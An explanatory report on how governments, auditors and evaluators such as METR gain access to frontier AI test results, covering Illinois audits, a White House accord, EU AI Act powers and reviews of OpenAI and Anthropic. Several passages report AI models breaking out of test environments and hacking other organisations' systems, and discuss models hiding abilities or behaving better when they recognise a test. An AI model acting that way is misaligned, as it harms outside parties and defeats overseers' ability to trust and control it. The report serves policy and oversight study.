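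The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. These materials should include some raw results, because an auditor could hardly confirm that a developer had added safeguards for scores above a 60% threshold without seeing the score. But the developer may argue that a summary is enough, and the audit clause has no procedure for settling the disagreement. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking, which would make it harder to review 1,000 transcripts.

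The auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to independently assess how dangerous the model is. If the virus model's developer followed a vague framework, the auditor might find nothing wrong. But if the framework contained a clear threshold and a rule for counting refusals, an auditor who found the 65% figure would have to describe any material deviation and the developer's explanation for it.

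The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy. They can ask to see the auditor's report, but the law again allows redactions. Oddly, the law also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, which implies that officials might sometimes have one.

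Illinois has therefore solved part of California's problem. An outside auditor will be able to compare the summary with the evidence, but the government will see less than the auditor does. Even the redacted report should be useful because it must describe what sort of information the auditor reviewed, so officials could learn whether the auditor read the transcripts or only the developer's account of them.

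Latham & Watkins expects there to be few qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may have no auditing experience. This is a reasonable argument for waiting until 2028. A developer's early auditors may also have few other clients, and so may not want to lose the developer's business.

The audits will reach well beyond Illinois because the law applies to any large developer whose models operate there. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer is unlikely to avoid them. The auditors will often check the frameworks and results behind the summaries that California receives, and California's officials will be able to read the redacted audit reports on the developers' websites.

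## The White House accord and its company-hired auditors

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six AI companies and President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. That deadline comes before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board.

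### What the companies agreed to do

The other signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated a draft, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed.

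Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
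2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It hears from the staff who run the controls and from auditors inside and outside the company, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

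The clause about hacking followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

The accord set no dates. In December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

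| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene the independent board committee to check on compliance |

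The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check. Since the audits have no completion deadline, the board committees could also hold their first meetings without an audit report.

### Where an auditor's finding goes

Suppose the company behind the invented virus test had signed the accord, and its auditor found in the transcripts that the model was right on 65% of the questions it answered. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which would have to make sure the company dealt with it. Zuckerberg described the same process to reporters, saying the companies will have their boards "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

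The four commitments do not cover whether the government or the public receives the report or a summary of it, so neither has to be shared any further. The December deadlines add only the roadmap, which is part of the plan and contains no findings.

Letting staff and auditors take warnings directly to the board, as the accord does, could still be valuable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such a warning could reach directors without going through those executives. The directors would still have to be willing to act, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who cause trouble.

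A finding might also get out of the company in other ways. If the board knew about the 65%, the company would struggle to claim good faith under California's law after publishing only that its model did worse than experts. A court could order the company to hand over the audit report in a lawsuit. Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. These possibilities put some pressure on a company to fix what its auditor finds, but they also give it a reason to hire an auditor who won't look at the transcripts.

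### Auditing controls without auditing results

An auditor could fulfil the accord without looking at them. The third commitment covers whether controls are working, so the auditor of the virus test might check that the company ran the test before release, that the right people approved the score, and that a score above 60% would have led to extra safeguards. The auditor could confirm all of this even if the 52% score was misleading.

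An audit of the results would start from the transcripts. The auditor would regrade a sample, count the refusals, check how many times the company ran the test and ask whether 52% was a fair measure of the model's ability. This audit would need more time, more access and people who understand virology.

The phrase "as intended" makes the difference larger, because the company decides what it intends. If its written rules tell the grader to count refusals as wrong answers, a grader that does so is working as intended. The auditor would be like the American meat inspectors who could only check whether a plant was following its own plan.

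However, an audit of controls may be the better tool for the accord's clause on hacking. An auditor can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without knowing any model's score. The auditor could also try to make a forbidden connection and see whether the company's monitoring raises an alarm. Such an inspection might well have prevented some of the incidents that led to the accord.

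The accord lets companies choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", and the choice could affect what the board learns. An accounting or security firm would probably be better at examining procedures, and a group such as METR at testing what a model can do. A company could hire both. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in *Fortune*, mentions a joint service from an American accountants' institute and a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

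### The government's own unpublished tests

The federal government examines models before release under a separate arrangement and tells the public almost nothing about it. Trump created the arrangement in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving government testers early access to new models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), sees the framework as a continuation of the model-testing promises that the Biden administration obtained from developers in 2023, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

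On August 4, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. The White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes the framework's reported 30-day review, during which submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. Even the developer's employees would have limited access. That could reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release, which many earlier proposals overlooked.

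The public sees neither the test method nor the results. If a model passes, outsiders can't tell whether the test was demanding. Smaller developers have complained about the secrecy, and some companies that release their model weights openly don't know whether they could submit a model.

| Who | Plan | Method | Raw results | Summary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: outside auditor | The controls under review | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Reaches its own, about the controls |
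| Accord: board committee | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Reports from staff and auditors | Yes |
| Accord: government and public | Roadmap for the controls | Nothing promised | Nothing promised | Nothing promised | Nothing promised |
| Executive order: government testers | Yes | Yes | From their own tests | Write their own | Reach their own |
| Executive order: public | No | No | No | No | No |

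A description of the thresholds and review steps need not include any test questions, which there are good reasons to keep secret. Officials might worry that developers would tune their models to barely pass a published threshold, but the developers most able to do that have already seen the framework.

The secrecy matters more if the reviews are not really voluntary, and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that they aren't. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. After that, the think tank argues, the framework amounted to a licensing system whose standards Congress never authorised and the public cannot read.

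### Arguments for voluntary audits

Supporters of the accord can point first to its speed. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and the companies signed within about a week. If they meet their deadline, they will have auditors about three months after that. Illinois's compulsory audits will start a year later, and Congress is slower still. But the accord was quick partly because it left out the difficult questions of who may audit, what an audit must cover and who reads the report. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes the approach but acknowledges open questions.

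Supporters can also argue that the companies understand their models best. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are complex. A company can direct an auditor to the riskiest systems, hire specialists and change the scope of the audit when a new model needs it. METR's reviews suggest outsiders can do useful work if a company gives them enough access. These are reasons to use expert auditors and give them access, but not to keep their findings inside the company.

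The argument about political control is stronger. An administration that received every audit report could use an awkward finding against a company it disliked and ignore a worse one at a company it favoured. Anthropic has reason to worry, given the export controls and Amodei's reputation among Trump's supporters as a "bogeyman", in Basu's phrase. If the report goes only to the board, officials can't use it this way.

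But a company could protect itself from political favouritism by publishing the findings with dangerous details removed, which is roughly what Illinois will require. Everyone would then see the findings at the same time, and officials would find it harder to single out one company.

### Independence, scope and penalties

Desai's main objection is that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, and stands to gain if companies have to use accredited auditors. But the gaps are easy to see in the text of the commitments.

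The company can also agree on a narrow scope with its auditor, and customers may then take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's controls have a serious fault, which a thorough audit would find 80% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time. Suppose also that neither audit would report a fault that wasn't there. After a clean report from either audit, the company could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found nothing wrong, but the chance of a fault would be about 17% (0.1 / 0.6) after the thorough audit and about 44% (0.4 / 0.9) after the narrow one.

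Desai would have auditors disclose their commercial ties before starting, explain their methods, and state what they left out. A company could publish this information without revealing any test results, and outsiders could use it to tell the two clean reports apart.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that miss a deadline or ignore an auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start, and its text states that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

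State law could make part of the promise enforceable sooner. If a company wrote its commitment to outside audits into the safety framework that California makes it follow, skipping an audit would break the law. The accord doesn't require any company to do this.

### Plans for stronger outside checks

Some of the same companies have discussed going further, with an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about it in September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The planned body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

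The comparison is promising because that organisation can demand a broker's records and fine or expel a firm that refuses. An AI body with similar powers could insist on transcripts and logs. But the authority is still only a plan, and it isn't settled who would run the tests or receive the results. If it only wrote testing standards and left developers to apply them, it would know little beyond the testing method.

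Congress is considering bills that could give outsiders more access. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation", sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which a regulator could hardly give responsibly without seeing some results. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would have the best chance of seeing transcripts and logs. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

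## The European Union's power to demand results

The European Commission already has much of the access that the American bills would give a new regulator. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand a developer's test results, test models itself, order changes and fine companies that refuse. By public accounts, it has so far only asked for information, and most of its known questions are about procedures rather than results.

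These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission's AI Office exercises most of them. They cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risks". The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The invented virus test would clearly involve the kind of risk the law covers.

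### Four articles of the AI Act

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to judge whether developers comply. The request must state its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to request documents first. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

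The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission can ask for the model weights, the source code, the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test, and any access that the developer's own employees have. This access would make it easier to catch a developer that answered test questions with responses to different inputs, a tactic that Goyal and colleagues simulated. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which helps keep their questions secret.

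*Article 93*, also from the European Commission, lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also require safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a bad score in the developer's own files is not enough for that order. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary grounds to think the developer broke the law.

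The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a developer with revenues of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. A 10% chance of paying that gives an expected penalty of $30 million, more than the $20 million that safeguards would have cost in the earlier Californian example. In that example, the expected penalty was only $200,000, from a 10% chance of paying two maximum fines of $1 million each. Fines under Article 101 must be proportionate, so actual ones may be much lower than the maximum.

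Officials must keep what they receive confidential. According to *Article 78*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's confidentiality rules, they must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, secure it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation extends these duties to outside experts and requires the Commission to consider any contracts the experts had with developers in at least the previous 12 months.

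Developers' duties under the Act took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. When enforcement began, the AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who might tell it which documents to ask for.

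### What the Model Report contains

The Act gives little detail on how to write up a test. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will assume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. Developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

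The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for two main documents. The first is a safety framework, in which the developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk but must justify them.

The other document, the Model Report, covers a particular model, and the developer must give it to the AI Office by the time that model goes on the market. The office can allow a short delay if it receives an interim report. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it brought out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance where that applies. Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy.

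The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the office asks. Random selection keeps the developer from choosing only flattering transcripts. The developer must add any other transcript that materially affects how the office should understand a risk.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The Code makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed under the Code, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This duty depends on the Code because the Act has no such requirement, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out.

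The public gets much less. Signatories only have to publish summaries if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report needs only a high-level description of the results, so the virus model's developer might be able to leave out the 52%.

| Who | Plan | Method | Raw results | Summary | Conclusion |
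|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, from the Code's documents | Yes | Yes | Scores and at least five samples per evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| AI Office, after an Article 91 request | Yes | Yes | Whatever it needs to assess compliance | Yes | Yes |
| AI Office, testing under Article 92 | Writes its own | Writes its own | Yes | Writes its own | Reaches its own |
| Public | In summary, if required | Not necessarily | No | High-level, if required | Not necessarily |

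Under the EU's arrangement, unlike the one in Illinois, the government can see more than any outside auditor is likely to.

### Checking a low score

Suppose the company behind the virus test has signed the Code. It reports that the model scored 52%, below its 60% threshold, and doesn't mention that the grader counted 200 refusals as wrong answers. The AI Office could investigate in five steps:

1. Read the Model Report. The office sees the score, the experts' 60%, the method and five random transcripts. Since a fifth of all the transcripts are refusals, the chance that at least one of the five is a refusal is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. One refusal would be a reason to question the score, but would not show how much refusals had lowered it.
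2. Ask for more samples. Among 100 random transcripts, the office should expect about 20 refusals and 52 right answers. That is 65% of the 80 questions the model tried to answer. The standard error would be about five points, so the office could conclude that refusals had lowered the score, but could not be confident that the model's ability was above the threshold.
3. Send an Article 91 request for all 1,000 transcripts, the logs of every run, the grading instructions and internal messages about the result. The office could then confirm the 65%, and might learn whether staff had noticed the refusals or had run the test several times. It would still depend on the developer to have kept full records and handed them over.
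4. Test the model under Article 92. The office could use new questions and a version of the model trained not to refuse. A score well above 60% would be strong evidence that the developer had understated the danger. A low score would be less informative, because a determined attacker might be better than the office's testers at bringing out the model's abilities.
5. Require safeguards, restrict the model or propose a fine. The office would still have to show that the developer broke a rule or that the risk was serious, because the 60% threshold is the developer's own and not a legal limit.

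The office might find a breach of the Code as early as the second step. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what people misusing the model could achieve. A developer that never tried to get around the refusals would struggle to meet that standard, whatever the model's true score.

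### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

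A method-only overseer could have asked nearly all of these questions. Mätzler notes that the office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties under the Act, which include evaluating models, so it may have asked for some results too. The questions and answers are not public.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their models' attacks on outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. A formal request has the advantage that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer.

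Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, could also prompt an evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel's members can send the AI Office an alert about a dangerous model, and a third of them can ask the Commission to request information. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents.

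### Does the law cover testing before release?

The investigations may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a company's internal tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another clause excludes research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the attacks because they happened during tests.

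The Commission could answer that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research, an argument Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter. The Code supports this reading, since it treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle. A more intuitive but weaker argument is that a test stops being internal once the model breaks into another company's systems. The Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these companies had not meant their models to attack anyone. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

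A broad exemption would leave the AI Office with less information about models that a company uses only internally. A developer that releases a model must submit a Model Report covering the relevant pre-release tests. If the developer never releases the model, the office may have no right to ask for that information. California's law at least requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

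### Staff, delay and leaks

Legal access is of little use to a regulator that lacks the staff to read what it gets. Earlier in 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. They might need outside virologists to judge the virus test, so the power to appoint experts is useful. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the Commission's slow enforcement of the law and limited resources for it.

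The law also gives the AI Office no general power to approve models before release. The office may receive a Model Report on the day the public gets the model, and the steps after that take time. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another before it imposes a fine. It must also give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before fining it. A model could do harm or become obsolete in the meantime. The emergency power to keep models off the market helps only if officials already have evidence of a violation.

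Developers can reasonably worry about leaks. An office that held transcripts and model weights from several companies would attract hackers and spies, and Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. But the risk depends on what officials take, and a score is far less sensitive than a copy of the weights. Because the July regulation allows officials to access the developer's own infrastructure, they could often test a model without taking a copy.

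Exposure could also discourage testing, but this worry applies mainly to exploratory work, since developers can't lawfully skip the evaluations that the Act requires.

### When to stop testing

Even an overseer with all the results may not know why the developer produced those and not others. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety claims depend on judgments that developers present as technical details, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

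One of Martino Lena's examples closely matches the virus test. When OpenAI measured the abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a task could have done it. The virus model gave 520 right answers and 200 refusals in 1,000 attempts, so OpenAI's rule would give it 72%. The same transcripts would give 52% if refusals counted as failures, or 65% if they were excluded. OpenAI's rule is cautious, and the company disclosed it, but did not present it in its report as a choice about which kind of error to prefer. Martino Lena also points to OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

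The decision to stop testing can be harder to see than a scoring rule. Suppose the virus model's testers spend two weeks improving their prompts, raise the score from 44% to 52%, and stop. They may have run out of ideas or reached the launch date, or they may have noticed that the score was approaching 60%. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask for the reason, but if nobody wrote it down, the Office would have to rely on what the staff chose to say.

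Martino Lena proposes that the office publish a standard list of the points at which developers make such judgments. Developers would have to place each decision on the list and explain it, but could still decide as they liked. The office could then compare companies and ask why one stopped testing much earlier than the rest.

This would probably be useful, and it wouldn't require developers to reveal more results. But a developer could fill in the list with bland explanations, much as meat plants wrote incomplete hazard analyses. The office would learn more if it also had the score from each round of elicitation. If the virus model was still gaining two points every few days when the testers stopped, the office would have good reason to think that 52% was too low.

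## METR's reviews of OpenAI's methods and Anthropic's risk evidence

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, can read only what a developer agrees to share, whereas the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses to show its test results. In October 2025, METR published a review of how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss-120b model. That review was fairly close to a pure check on method. A year later, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them, and read examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. METR ran no tests of its own for either review, though it has tested other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

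### The worst case for gpt-oss

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone can download them, train the model further and stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore did this retraining itself, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. It wanted to test whether a malicious actor could bring the model to "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model would not reach that level, and released the weights.

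OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it. Retraining a model on this scale takes equipment and skills that few organisations outside the major developers have, so an outsider's attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case. This is a good reason not to ask METR to redo the experiments, but it doesn't justify withholding the results from METR. OpenAI did share some of them.

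METR received a draft paper describing the method, a detailed account of the training data and tasks, and preliminary results and transcripts from o4-mini, which OpenAI had retrained in the same way. METR and other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting. The reviewers could not see how gpt-oss itself performed, because OpenAI waited for their recommendations before running the experiments on it.

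OpenAI required METR's recommendations to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, the review did not cover dangers that could arise if a biology start-up heavily retrained the model and published its own version.

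METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a biology test | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Retrain the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors | Implemented |
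| Plot how biology and cyber scores change when the model gets more computing power to answer | Published this for one test | Implemented |
| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing power | Defined them in the published paper | Implemented |
| Report refusal rates before and after retraining | Published several graphs for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for "High" capability | Described a general process and declined to share its thresholds | Partly addressed |

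METR was fairly generous in counting this recommendation as implemented. It had asked for plots covering both biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI provided them for only one test.

### How preliminary results affected the review

A reviewer who had never seen a score could have written most of these recommendations. Anyone who read the method carefully might have asked about refusals or noticed that OpenAI had not said how skilled its imagined attacker was. But without the scores, the reviewer could not have known which test deserved the most attention.

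METR had scores from o3, an earlier model that was close to OpenAI's High threshold. o3 had beaten human experts on every biology test but ProtocolQA, one of four, so whether OpenAI rated a new model as High could depend heavily on that test. OpenAI said ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests did not measure. The invented virus test plays a similar role. Two of METR's six urgent recommendations were about ProtocolQA, and METR had good reason to rank them so highly only because it knew how o3 had scored.

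METR also needed results to check whether OpenAI's next step, training a version of gpt-oss not to refuse, had worked. It read the published paper, which included graphs for that version. An overseer who saw only the methods could have confirmed that OpenAI planned to remove the refusals, but would have had to rely on the company's claim that the training worked.

Even with this evidence, METR concluded only that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations and that the criteria for High remained a concern. It did not certify that gpt-oss was safe or that OpenAI was right to rate it below High.

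OpenAI said publicly that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. The figures in METR's table add up to eight, perhaps because METR gave only partial credit for the recommendation about criteria. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but three of the other 11. It turned down most of the six requests for additional evaluations, implementing two. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for each recommendation it declined.

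The disputed criteria were part of the plan, which a method-only overseer is supposed to see. OpenAI first told METR that it decides whether a model is High through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

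The two answers could both be true, since a company can set a threshold in advance and then treat a score above it as one of several considerations. But outsiders can't tell how much the threshold constrains the decision. They are like someone who knows the virus model scored 52% but doesn't know the threshold was 60%.

METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. It accepts that this is difficult when tests change, and suggests that developers could instead update the thresholds but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. This would take little effort and would not require developers to disclose any results.

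OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text and asked for one material change. METR's discussion of the criteria for High had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the removal and says its conclusions stayed the same. Readers still lost relevant information, because outsiders compare early plans with final versions to find out whether a developer changed its criteria. Readers also can't check whether the removed passage was innocuous.

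### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic asked METR to review something much broader than a set of experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Five of its eight claims carry most of the weight:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
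2. The kinds of misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would do little harm on average.
3. It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic knowing.
4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations would also do little harm on average.
5. If a model in the second or fourth category did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

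Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has the hidden, pervasive misalignment described in the third claim. It is therefore very important to show that no such model exists.

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for this: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each supports a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. But experience with earlier models and tests of current ones both rely largely on observing behaviour, so both could mislead if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations.

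In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

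METR can consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is not very dangerous, even if nobody has established what its goals are. But someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of what METR found.

The doubt about detection matters a great deal to an overseer because a clean result from weak checks gives little reassurance, as with the narrow audits that the White House accord permits. Reviewing the method is therefore essential, although, as Cotra argues, nobody has settled methods for this sort of danger.

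A risk that is low because a model's abilities are limited may also stay low only until the next model. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread complicated instructions and prioritised poorly. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

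These tests measure the ability to automate research, so they don't directly measure the ability to cause a catastrophe, whose limits reassured Jurkovic and colleagues. But they suggest that outsiders could struggle to tell when that ability is no longer limited.

### What readers of the public version missed

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. The examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is unusually direct evidence that withholding details can give public readers too favourable a view, because the same reviewers could compare both sets of evidence on the same question.

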